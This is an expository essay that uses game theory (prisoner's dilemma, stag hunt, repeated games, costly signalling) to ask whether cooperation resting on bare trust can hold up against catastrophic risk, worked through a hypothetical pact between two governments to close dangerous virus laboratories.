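# Is cooperation that rests on trust, with no plan for defection, stable against catastrophic risk?

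## What it means to rely on trust against a catastrophe

Some agreements consist only of promises. For example, two governments might each run laboratories that breed more dangerous strains of a virus. Both find the work useful, but they know that a strain could escape or end up in a weapon, so they promise each other to close the laboratories for good. Each expects the other to keep its word, and neither asks for inspectors, stockpiles vaccine, keeps its own scientists in practice, or decides what it would do if it learned that the other had kept one laboratory running.

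Political philosophers have long asked whether this kind of cooperation can last, and game theorists and scholars of international politics have studied the question with formal models since the 1950s. The question is harder when a single breach could cause a catastrophe, meaning a loss so large and irreversible that the parties cannot return to their earlier dealings. The injured side in a broken trade deal can retaliate, renegotiate and try again, but a government that has lost most of its population to an epidemic cannot.

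### Payoffs, equilibrium and two games

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how interactions among rational players produce outcomes, measured by the players' own preferences, that none of them may have intended. In the virus example, each government can cooperate by keeping to the agreed restraint or defect by breaking it, openly or in secret. This gives four possible outcomes, and a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player. The payoffs are conventionally labelled T (the temptation) for defecting alone, R (the reward) for cooperating together, P (the punishment) for defecting together, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. In this example, T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

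| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

For much of the analysis only the order of the numbers counts. Their sizes start to matter once a player has to weigh probabilities.

Governments sometimes write such rankings down. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on why states that want peace still arm against each other, reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases, Britain building alone (T), Russia building alone (S) and both building (P), and favoured building. He left out the case in which neither builds (R), and Jervis remarks that this strongly biased the analysis.

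When T is greater than R, R greater than P, and P greater than S, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story in which a prosecutor offers each of two accomplices, alone in separate cells, leniency in return for a confession. If government B closes its laboratories, government A gets 4 by closing its own and 5 by secretly keeping one. If B cheats, A gets 0 by closing and 2 by cheating too. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation, because A does better by defecting in either case. B's reasoning is the same, so both end up with 2 when both could have had 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so neither has to suspect the other of anything to reason this way.

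*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) introduced the concept of equilibrium that most later work uses to describe stable outcomes in a game. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs fixed. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 4 to 5 by defecting alone.

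The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The role of decentralized punishment* points out that if two players in a single prisoner's dilemma agree to cooperate, each still has an incentive to break the agreement unless it is binding. A promise can matter if breaking it hurts the player, through a guilty conscience or a damaged reputation. But that changes the payoffs, so the players may no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

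One such game is the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. It results if T falls from 5 to 3 and the other payoffs stay the same, so that each government prefers a world without the laboratories to a secret lead. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, because each government does best by matching what it expects the other to do (4 against 3 if it expects cooperation, 2 against 0 if it expects defection). The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can take a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can leave to catch a hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, argues that rational hunters can get the deer but need "a measure of trust", since a hunter who stays at his post risks going home with nothing.

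In game theory, trust is a belief about what the other side will do. A player's best move in a stag hunt depends on that belief, but in a prisoner's dilemma played once, even well-founded trust doesn't change the best move.

*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both games are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that scholars need a better account of how parties enforce agreements when no authority stands above them. This objection seems right against an analysis that stops at a four-cell table, which has one round, two players, no inspectors and no way to respond to a breach. The table is still a useful starting point because it separates the wish to exploit from the fear of being exploited. One can then add the missing features and see what each changes.

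### Bare trust, conditional cooperation and verification

The two governments in the example practise bare trust, meaning that each keeps cooperating whatever the other does and has no plan for defection. This is stronger than ordinary trust, which people usually withdraw when someone lets them down.

David Hume's example of two farmers helps to mark the difference. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help, but whoever helps first must rely on the other to return the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four policies open to the farmer who moves second: help regardless, refuse regardless, copy what the first farmer did, or do the opposite. Helping regardless is the conduct of bare trust. Copying is conditional cooperation, which continues only while the others are seen to cooperate. (Hume's farmers expect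 no gratitude from each other, work alone, and both lose their harvests.)

Conditional cooperation can be mild or harsh. Skyrms describes a harsh form, the trigger strategy, in which a player begins by cooperating and retaliates against anyone who defects. Every form depends on seeing what the other side does. A farmer can see whether his neighbour turned up, but a government may have no way of finding out what happens in a sealed laboratory abroad. In that case, even a firm intention to reopen its own laboratories in response to cheating will have no effect, and the government will act just as it would if it relied on trust alone.

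In cooperation with verification, the parties check by inspection, measurement or intelligence that each is doing what it promised. Jervis writes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other state will not develop aggressive intentions later, but it can relieve present worries and give warning of future dangers. The parties also need a plan for responding to violations. If two governments exchange inspectors but have no idea what they would do about a bad report, they are still relying on bare trust, though with better information.

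All three arrangements require some trust. A government that admits inspectors and prepares a response to defection still trusts the inspectors to look in the right places. The arrangements differ in what a government can fall back on if its trust turns out to be mistaken.

### What "stable" can mean

People who call an agreement stable may have quite different things in mind, and an agreement can pass one test and fail another.

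People who call cooperation stable may mean that nobody gains by defecting. An equilibrium provides this stability against temptation. The virus pact lacks it in a single round with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 while cooperating yields 4. Lowering the temptation payoff, T, from 5 to 3 would make the pact stable in this sense.

They may instead mean that the arrangement survives errors and suspicion. Nash gave a small example showing that an equilibrium may not. Two players each choose between two moves, and each gets 1 if both choose the first move and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second move is an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing alone, but Nash labelled it an example of instability. Even the slightest chance that the other player will switch is reason enough to switch as well.

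In the virus pact, an error might be a contaminated water sample that looks like proof of cheating, or a laboratory director who ignores his orders. Suspicion can also arise without an error. In Jervis's account of the stag hunt, a hunter may leave his post even though he would rather have the deer. He might think that a companion has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts a third hunter. If he says so, the others have more reason to expect him to leave. That makes them more likely to leave, which in turn gives him more reason to go.

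Skyrms reports models in which this sort of fragility is severe. Members of a group revise their choices based on experience and occasionally change them at random. Chance can move the group from hunting stag to hunting hare or back again, but when random changes are rare, the group spends almost all its time hunting hare. These models describe populations that adapt step by step, and two governments with diplomats and long memories are not much like them. Skyrms himself mentions experiments in which people hunted stag at some risk to themselves. The more modest lesson that carries over is that cooperation can break down even when everyone prefers it and nobody has a reason to leave it.

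Finally, people may mean that the arrangement holds for long enough. Some dangers end. For example, a vaccine that worked against every strain would make the closed laboratories much less important. Until the danger ends, the pact has to hold every year, and the relevant measure is the hazard, the probability per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Jervis observes that decision makers cannot bind themselves or their successors, however sincerely they support the status quo. Over time, new leaders come to power, values shift, and unforeseen opportunities appear, so a pact that tempted neither side when it was signed may tempt one of them twelve years later. Habit or luck may also carry a pact through a short danger even though both sides had good reason to break it. An agreement's survival is therefore weak evidence that it was stable in either of the other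 senses.

### Shared and one-sided loss

The virus laboratories could lead to ruin in two ways, and they alter the table differently.

Suppose that government B keeps a laboratory open, a strain escapes, and the epidemic kills people in both countries. This is a shared loss because it harms every party, including the defector. The risk of it lowers T, P and S, the payoffs in outcomes where somebody has defected, but not R. Now suppose that B secretly vaccinates its own population and releases the strain on purpose. This is a one-sided loss because it harms only the party that kept its word. The risk of it lowers only S, and B's payoff for defecting may even rise.

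A shared catastrophe and a one-sided one may look equally terrible to the government that closed its laboratories, but only the shared one gives the other government a self-interested reason not to cheat. That government has to weigh the harm it would suffer, in proportion to how likely it thinks an escape is, against the advantage of defecting. A one-sided catastrophe would do it no harm.

Jervis draws a related distinction between what a state loses if others exploit it and what it loses if cooperation breaks down altogether. The best situation, he argues, is one in which a state would not suffer greatly from being cheated but would suffer greatly in the long run from a general breakdown. His example of the opposite case is a hunter who will starve unless he eats that day, and who is likely to go after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and has great trust in his companions. A party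 facing a one-sided catastrophe is in much the same position. Shared loss fits Jervis's general breakdown less neatly, because one defector can bring it on everybody while the others are still cooperating.

The parties may also disagree about which kind of loss they face, or how large it is. Jervis recounts that in the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country's margin of safety would protect it even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe nearly certain. In the terms used here, they disagreed about S. Parties can also disagree about a shared loss. A government that is sure its own laboratories cannot leak will leave the escape out of its T, so the shared danger will restrain only the side that believes in it.

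### Provision for defection, and the order of questions

Provision for defection is whatever a party prepares in case another breaks the agreement, and it comes in four kinds. Detection reveals a breach while there is still time to act on it. A response is an action, prepared in advance, that removes the gain from defecting or punishes the defector. A reserve capacity, such as a team of practised scientists, lets a cooperating party defend itself or catch up. Limits on the damage reduce what any one breach can destroy. Examples are a stock of vaccine and splitting one large transaction into many small ones, an idea Jervis takes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

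In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) names three conditions that help explain why cooperation between states succeeds or fails: the structure of the payoffs, the weight of future dealings, and the number of players. Oye also includes the ability to tell cooperation from defection. If a breach could be catastrophic, it also matters whether the parties would have any future dealings afterward. These questions should come before the record of past agreements, because forty years without a breach under another treaty are little evidence of stability until one knows whether its parties faced similar temptations and could have survived a violation.

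1. What are the payoffs? This includes whether the possible loss is shared or one-sided, and whether each party sees it that way.
2. Will the parties deal with each other again, and how much do they care about those later rounds compared with the present one?
3. Can one defection be final, so that no later round is left in which to answer it?
4. How many parties are there, and how many of them could cause the catastrophe alone? In some games a single defector is enough, as when one polluter spoils a lake for everyone around it.
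5. What became of comparable agreements, both those that provided for defection and those that did not?
6. What provision does this agreement have, would it work in the time available, and what does it cost the parties in money, secrecy and goodwill?

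## How much trust a single encounter requires

Suppose the two governments with virus laboratories choose only once, at the same moment, whether to close them, and never deal with each other again. Neither can retaliate later or earn a reputation. Government A can base its choice only on the payoffs and its estimate of the probability, p, that B will close its laboratories.

### The trust threshold

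If A cooperates, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

Collecting the terms gives

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is A's advantage from matching B's cooperation, weighted by the chance that B cooperates. On the right is A's loss from cooperating alone, weighted by the chance that B defects. Solving for p gives

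p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The fraction is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of B's cooperation at which A should cooperate. In the stag hunt, where T is 3, it is (2 − 0) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 0)), or two thirds. If A is only 60% sure that B will cooperate, A can expect 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from cooperating and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from defecting, so it will defect even though it prefers mutual cooperation to every other outcome.

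In the prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, so R − T is −1 and the condition becomes −p > 2(1 − p). No probability satisfies it, because the left side is never positive and the right side is never negative. The fraction equals 2, which is too large to be a probability. As p rises from 0 to 1, the expected loss from cooperating rather than defecting falls only from 2 to 1.

So trust can only change a self-interested party's choice if R is greater than T. A shared loss can bring that about.

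### A loss that strikes everyone

Assume that each government that keeps its laboratories open creates an independent 10% chance of an escape, and that an escape lowers each government's payoff by C. A second escape adds no further loss. The chance of a loss is then 10% if one government defects and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, if both do.

| | No risk of escape | With the risk | With C = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
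| **R** (both cooperate) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **T** (defect alone) | 5 | 5 − 0.10C | 3.5 |
| **P** (both defect) | 2 | 2 − 0.19C | −0.85 |
| **S** (cooperate alone) | 0 | 0 − 0.10C | −1.5 |

If B cooperates, A gains 1 by defecting but adds ten percentage points of risk, so A benefits from defecting only if 0.10C is less than 1, meaning C is below 10. If B defects, A gains 2 by also defecting but adds nine percentage points of risk, so A benefits only if 0.09C is less than 2, meaning C is below about 22.

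When C is below 10, each government does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 10 and about 22, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual defection are both equilibria. When C is above about 22, each does better by showing restraint, whatever the other does, so A would close its laboratories even if it were sure that B was cheating.

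Trust matters only in the middle range of C. At C = 15, R − T is 0.5 and P − S is −0.85 + 1.5 = 0.65, so the trust threshold is 0.65 / 1.15, or about 0.57. For any C in this range, the threshold is (2 − 0.09C) / (1 + 0.01C), which gives 0.82 at C = 12 and 0.17 at C = 20. Restraint requires less trust as the catastrophe gets worse, because the defector shares the loss.

The result for very large losses depends on how tempting it is to defect alone. Jervis points out that if mutual defection becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game can turn into Chicken, in which each side wants to exploit the other but will give way if it expects the other to stand firm. If T rises from its original 5 to 7, defecting alone gains 3 and is worthwhile until C reaches 30, while joining a defector still stops being worthwhile at about 22. Between those values, B does best by defecting if it is confident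 that A will hold back. Bare trust then invites defection, because A's known restraint makes it safe for B to defect. Jervis's example is de Gaulle, who successfully threatened to break up the Common Market because his partners valued it too much to test his threat.

### A loss that strikes only the trusting party

If C stays at 15 and T at its original 5, but B could also use its strain against a country that had given up its defences, S falls from 0 to −10 before the shared risk is counted, and to −11.5 after. P − S rises to −0.85 + 11.5 = 10.65, and the threshold becomes 10.65 / 11.15, or about 0.96.

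Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium, because S doesn't affect what A should do if B cooperates. But a government that is 90% sure of its partner, which would have cooperated comfortably before, now expects 2.45 from cooperating and about 3.07 from defecting. C must also be higher before restraint is the better choice whatever the partner does. Joining a defector now gains 12 rather than 2, so it remains the better response until C reaches about 133.

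Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited most strongly drives states apart, and that international life is less brutal than it might be because states are less vulnerable than people. He contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria would already have been in grave danger by the time it could be sure of an aggressor, so it claimed a right to intervene in its neighbours' affairs.

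By the same reasoning, protection can make trust easier. Jervis describes a proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay, since nobody would need to rush out ahead of the others. In the virus example, a vaccine stock that raised S from its original −10 to −2 would lower A's threshold for trusting B from 0.96 to 0.84, because A would have less to lose by being wrong about B.

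### When suspicion causes the breakdown

Other precautions have the opposite effect. Jervis's central concept, the security dilemma, is that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. But Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy large enough to do that could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. The British recognized the threat from Germany's new fleet more readily than they recognized that their own fleet threatened Germany.

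The case for trust is strongest in the middle range of C. In the earlier example, where C = 15 and there is no one-sided loss, each government's threshold is 0.57. Each prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome and thinks the other is 80% likely to comply. Before the date for closing the laboratories, A's parliament pays for a sealed reserve laboratory in case B cheats. B's intelligence service cannot tell a reserve laboratory from a secret weapons programme, so B lowers its estimate of the chance that A will cooperate to 50%. That is below the threshold, so B should defect, and A, expecting this, should defect too. Each then gets −0.85 instead of 4, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 19%. Neither government was greedy or irrational, and the pact would have held if A had not paid for the reserve laboratory.

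A party that assumes the worst can therefore bring it about. Jervis adds that leaders who overlook the security dilemma misread the reaction they provoke. Knowing that their own arms are defensive, they conclude that only an aggressor could object. He quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson compared any nation that felt threatened by the treaty to guilty people who flee when nobody is chasing them.

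*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) describes a recent example in which each side presented itself as the one keeping to the existing arrangement. At a conference in 2022, the American defence secretary said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed but China's had, while the Chinese defence minister said that Taiwanese independence forces and outside powers were the ones changing the status quo.

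But the argument shows only that confidence is valuable and easy to damage, not that a particular partner deserves it. Jervis himself gives the counterexample. British leaders were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Their policy was well suited to reassuring a Germany that wanted to preserve the status quo, but in Jervis's judgment it "helped destroy Europe".

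The case for trust is a stronger argument against some precautions than others. Jervis holds that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The argument is strong against a reserve laboratory, which looks just like cheating. A stock of vaccine against known strains is more ambiguous, since it could also protect a country that planned to release one of those strains. The argument is weak against better hospital ventilation, which would hardly worry anyone.

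### Showing that one can be trusted

If suspicion does so much harm, a trustworthy government needs some way to show that it can be trusted. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of how it can do so in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the believed probability that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. The trust threshold concerns what the other side will do, which can differ from what it wants, because a party that would like to cooperate may still defect out of fear.

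Acemoglu and Wolitzky set out the basic model. Each player is either normal, with the preferences of a stag hunter, or bad, and bad players always take the hostile action. If either player thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, the only equilibrium is conflict, even when both are normal, because the other player foresees the hostile action and responds in kind. If normal opponents cooperate, the condition for a normal player to cooperate is again the trust threshold.

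Researchers disagree about how often such tragedies happen. In his book chapter *The Spiral of Fear*, Kydd concludes that conflicts between two states that want only security probably make up a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. Usually at least one side is expansionist. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept this for a single encounter but find that it need not hold once the parties meet repeatedly and can misread each other's actions.

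Kydd's answer to mistrust is the costly signal, an act that a trustworthy party is willing to perform and an untrustworthy one is not. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model in a laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In their experiment, two players meet twice. A benign player gets $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. A hostile player gets $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for defecting alone, and the other payoffs are the same. In the first meeting, all payoffs are multiplied by a factor α, which makes that meeting matter less or more than the second.

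A benign player's trust threshold in a single meeting is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.33), or one half. Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign. This is below the threshold, so nobody should cooperate without further evidence. Suppose also that benign players cooperate in the first meeting, hostile players defect, and everyone correctly infers who is benign. Would any player want to deviate from this pattern?

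- A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up $0.33 × α in the first meeting, whatever the other player does. If the other player is benign, the pretence is worth an extra $0.67 in the second meeting, and since this happens one time in three, the expected gain is about $0.22. Pretending pays only if α is below about 0.67.
- A benign player who cooperates in the first meeting accepts an expected loss of about $0.11 × α, because the other player is probably hostile. The reward is the same one-in-three chance of an extra $0.67 in the second meeting, again worth about $0.22. Cooperating is worthwhile as long as α is below 2.

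A cooperative act proves good intentions when the stakes of the first meeting fall in a middle range. If they are too low, hostile players can fake cooperation, and if they are too high, benign players won't risk cooperating. Kydd argues that a suitable middle range always exists, because both types lose equally from being exploited but only the hostile type gives up a gain by not exploiting the other player. He concludes that security seekers can reach cooperation "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". His main historical case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who reassured the United States in the late 1980s with military withdrawals that an expansionist leader would not have made.

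Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, and varied both α and the initial probability that a player was benign. The results supported much of the theory. Fewer than 60% of cooperative signals came from benign players when α was 0.2, compared with nearly 85% when it was 2. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second meeting when the stakes of the first had been moderate.

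The students still cooperated far less than the model predicts. When initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to reach mutual cooperation in the second meeting 60 to 80% of the time, even with moderate stakes in the first. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, which makes the shortfall more informative. But the students were playing anonymous strangers for a dollar, without the diplomats, advisers and months of deliberation that governments have, so the percentages themselves should not be applied to treaties.

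In this model, a partner's good record can be misleading. When initial trust is high and the first meeting matters little, hostile players cooperate in the first meeting along with everyone else, then defect when more is at stake. Benign players know this can happen but cooperate anyway because their trust is above the threshold. That gamble is reasonable when only a dollar is at stake. If the second meeting carried the one-sided loss described above, a partner's earlier cooperation over small stakes would do little to raise A's trust to 96%.

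Yoder and Haynes test Kydd against offensive realism, which holds that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and so must plan for the worst. They call this reasoning incoherent as a theory of rational states, since a rational state would take credible signals into account. Planning for the worst means acting as though p were zero, which gives up a great deal of possible cooperation if the trust threshold is 0.57. But offensive realists seem close to right if the threshold is 0.96, because a rational government will seldom be 96% sure of a rival and so will usually act as they would.

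### When the parties disagree about the danger

All of this assumed that both governments put the same value on C. If A thinks that C is 15 and B thinks that it is 5, A is in a stag hunt and B is in a prisoner's dilemma. If A cooperates, B gets 4.5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, by its own estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes lopsided games of this kind, in which defection is the better choice for only one player, but the other, knowing this, defects too. Here A would expect B to defect and would do the same, because it would get −0.85 by defecting and −1.5 by cooperating alone. Both laboratories would stay open, although A would have kept the pact with a partner who shared its view.

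If A instead thought that C was 30, it would close its laboratories whether or not it trusted B, since −3 is better than −3.7. B would keep its own open and gain the advantage. A would be right to hold back, but by its own estimate it would still face a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Disagreement about the probability of an escape has the same effect as disagreement about its harm, because a lone defector considers only the product of the two. Suppose both governments accept that C is 15. If B thinks its own laboratories have a 5% chance of an escape, it expects to gain 1 and lose 0.75 by defecting. It would prefer to keep the pact only if its estimate exceeded one in fifteen, about 6.7%.

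More often, A will not know what B believes. Suppose A estimates C at 15 and expects B to cooperate unless B's own estimate is below 10. With only the shared loss, A can tolerate up to a 43% chance that B is such a sceptic. Adding the one-sided loss reduces this to about 4%. B needs similar confidence in A. Two governments that both estimate C at 15 can still defect if each suspects the other of taking the danger lightly.

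In Kydd's terms, a government that sincerely estimates C at 5 is untrustworthy, whatever its character. It would rather exploit cooperation than return it, because it sees no great harm in doing so. It is in one respect easier to deal with than a greedy government, because evidence may change its mind. If A published the records of its past leaks and persuaded B that C was 15, B would become trustworthy.

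New evidence can also undo a pact. If B's scientists developed safer containment and B's estimate of C dropped from 15 to 9, B would do better by breaking its promise, even though its government was as honest as before. If B had made a sacrifice a year earlier to show good faith, it would have been sincere at the time, and A would have no reason to doubt it until someone inspected the laboratory.

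## What repeated dealings can and cannot enforce

Governments rarely deal with each other only once. If the two governments in the example decide every year whether to keep their laboratories closed, A can respond next year if B cheats this year, and B knows it. That prospect can make cooperation worthwhile even with the original payoffs (T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0), for which no amount of trust was enough in a single encounter. The results below assume that both sides can still choose after a defection, so they do not hold if a defection can end the game.

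### How much the future has to count

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. A payoff of 4 is worth 4δ today if it comes next year and 4δ² if it comes the year after. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the dealings will stop. A government that values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and sees a 10% chance that the dealings will end before then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash had already treated impatience and the chance of ending as equivalent in his comments on a 1950 experiment. There he also described the harshest trigger strategy, now called grim trigger, which answers a single defection by defecting in every later round.

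If A plays grim trigger, B can cooperate and get R in every round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) today. Or B can defect, which brings T once and P in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the example, B keeps the pact if it values next year at more than 1/3 of this year, because cheating gains it 1 in the year it cheats and loses it 2 in every later year. Even a government that values next year at only 40% of this year would therefore keep the pact.

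If A instead practises bare trust, B gets 4 a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting for as long as the dealings last, so B's best reply at any δ is to defect in every round. Patience makes things worse for A. With a δ of 0.99, B's extra gains from defecting are worth 100 today, compared with 1 in a single encounter, while A gets nothing in any round.

So B's restraint depends on the response it expects, not on the length of the relationship. If A would never reopen its laboratories but B believes it would, the pact holds until B tests A or learns the truth. A government that announces unconditional trust gives up this protection.

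The general result is the folk theorem. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proved it for threats to return to the equilibrium of the single game, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) extended it to harsher threats. In a prisoner's dilemma, A can punish B most by defecting, which leaves B with at most 2. The theorem implies that if the players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each an average of more than 2 can be an equilibrium.

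That covers many patterns. In one, A openly reopens its laboratories every third year while B keeps its own closed. A averages about 4.3 and B about 2.7, and B accepts this because the alternative is 2 forever. Defection by both sides in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. The theorem shows that lasting cooperation between self-interested parties is possible, but it gives no reason to expect it in a particular case.

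Players must also be willing to carry out their threats. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move, won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that the strategy's success depended on the tournament's design and payoffs. Tit for tat deters B at the same δ of 1/3. But if both sides play it and B defects once, A's retaliation starts a cycle in which each gets 5 one year and 0 the next. If A overlooked the breach, both would return to 4 a year. Overlooking it is better for A at any δ above 1/4, so B has some reason to doubt the threat. Grim trigger is more credible because once each side expects the other to defect, defecting is the best it can do. But the punishment also lowers A's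 payoff by 2 a year, so B may hope to talk A out of it.

### Late detection

A has so far learned of each defection before the next round. If it takes A k rounds to notice, B collects T for k rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the same payoffs, δ must reach about 0.80 if A needs five rounds and about 0.90 if it needs ten. A government with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would keep the pact if it expected to get away with cheating for ten years, but would break it if it expected eleven.

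Inspectors are more likely to work by chance than by a timetable. If B's cheating has a probability q of coming to light in each round, B's gain of 1 from a year of cheating has to be weighed against a q chance of losing 2 in every later year. B keeps the pact when

q ≥ (1 − δ) / 2δ.

The chance of exposure needed to deter a partner is only about 5.6% a year if its δ is 0.9, but 50% if its δ is 0.5. Weak inspection can therefore deter a patient partner, provided that exposure does end the cooperation. As q falls towards zero, the δ that cooperation needs rises towards 1, and if A cannot detect defection at all, repetition cannot enforce cooperation.

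Deterring B is also different from protecting A. With a 5.6% chance of detection each year, a government that cheated anyway would go undetected for 18 years on average. That may be tolerable when S is 0, but it matters a great deal if each of those years exposes A to a one-sided loss.

### Mistakes

Under grim trigger, one defection ends cooperation permanently, so a mistake will eventually end the pact. If each government defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the chance that at least one does so in a given round is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2%. The pact then lasts about 50 rounds on average, and half of all such pacts collapse by round 35. False alarms have the same effect, because A reacts to what it believes happened.

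Tit for tat lets cooperation resume, but slowly. One accident starts the cycle of alternating retaliation, which lasts until a second accident either restores cooperation or turns the cycle into mutual defection. Over a long enough period, two players using tit for tat spend equal time in all four cells of the table, however rare their mistakes are. Each averages 2.75, closer to the payoff for mutual defection than for cooperation.

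A milder response does better. Suppose that after any defection both sides defect for one round and then cooperate again. With errors in 1% of rounds, each government averages about 3.9. But a short punishment deters only partners who care more about the future. B now loses 2 once for its gain of 1, so δ must be at least 1/2. A two-round punishment needs a δ of about 0.37, close to the 1/3 that grim trigger needs, so forgiving after a few rounds sacrifices very little deterrence.

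Forgiveness also does well in computer models, but it isn't guaranteed to win. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) tested simple strategies against each other in a game where players take turns and make random errors. The populations settled into a small number of outcomes. In the cooperative one, the leading strategy was Forgiver, which punishes a defection and then tries to restore cooperation. In one of the others, everyone always defected, and in another, everyone played grim trigger.

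Parties to repeated dealings must also decide how strongly to react to one bad report. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin 2018) studies a large population whose members meet a new partner each time and know only a few of that partner's past actions. Cooperation can last there if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator, as it does in the running example (2 against 1). Under the strategies that sustain it, everyone cooperates with a partner who has no known defections and defects against one who has two or more, but a single known defection draws retaliation only some of the time. Two governments that face each other every year are in a different position, but they too could decide in advance to respond less strongly to one ambiguous sample than to two.

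### A known last round

Everything above depends on there always being some chance of another round. If both governments knew that a universal vaccine would make the pact unnecessary in exactly ten years, both would defect in year ten because there would be no future cooperation to protect. Since they would defect in year ten whatever happened in year nine, cooperating in year nine would earn no reward either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both would defect from the start. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the "perverse unimportance of repetition". An end date that nobody can predict lowers δ but does not have this effect.

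People don't seem to reason this way over long periods. In the experiment Nash commented on, two colleagues of the researchers played a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row and did not defect every time. Nash put this down to the difficulty of reasoning backward through a hundred moves.

Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that even perfect reasoners may cooperate if they are slightly unsure about each other. In a rough calculation with n rounds left and no discounting, B thinks that A plays tit for tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. If B cooperates until A defects, it gets 4n against tit for tat and 2(n − 1) against a defector. If B always defects, it gets 5 + 2(n − 1) against tit for tat and 2n against a defector. Cooperating is better when q is above 2 / (2n − 1), which is about 1% with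 100 rounds left and 22% with five. A selfish A can work this out too, so it has reason to act like a tit-for-tat player so that B continues to think it may be one. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not grow with the length of the game, so in a long game cooperation lasts until fairly near the end.

B has a reason to cooperate here because it suspects that A might retaliate, and would have none if it suspected instead that A might be unconditionally trusting.

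### The risk of going first

The condition δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) does not contain S, A's payoff for cooperating alone, because it assumes that B is certain to start by cooperating. A government about to close its laboratories is unlikely to be certain that the other side will cooperate.

To see what the uncertainty does, let each side choose between grim trigger and defecting in every round. With a δ of 0.9, the average payoffs per round, with later rounds discounted, are:

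| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 4, 4 | 1.8, 2.3 |
| **A always defects** | 2.3, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt. Repetition has made trust relevant where it wasn't before, but it hasn't removed the need for trust. A's trust threshold is now only 0.2 / (1.7 + 0.2), or about 11%. But if S is −20, the 1.8 falls to −0.2 and the threshold rises to 56%. If S is −100, the threshold is 86%.

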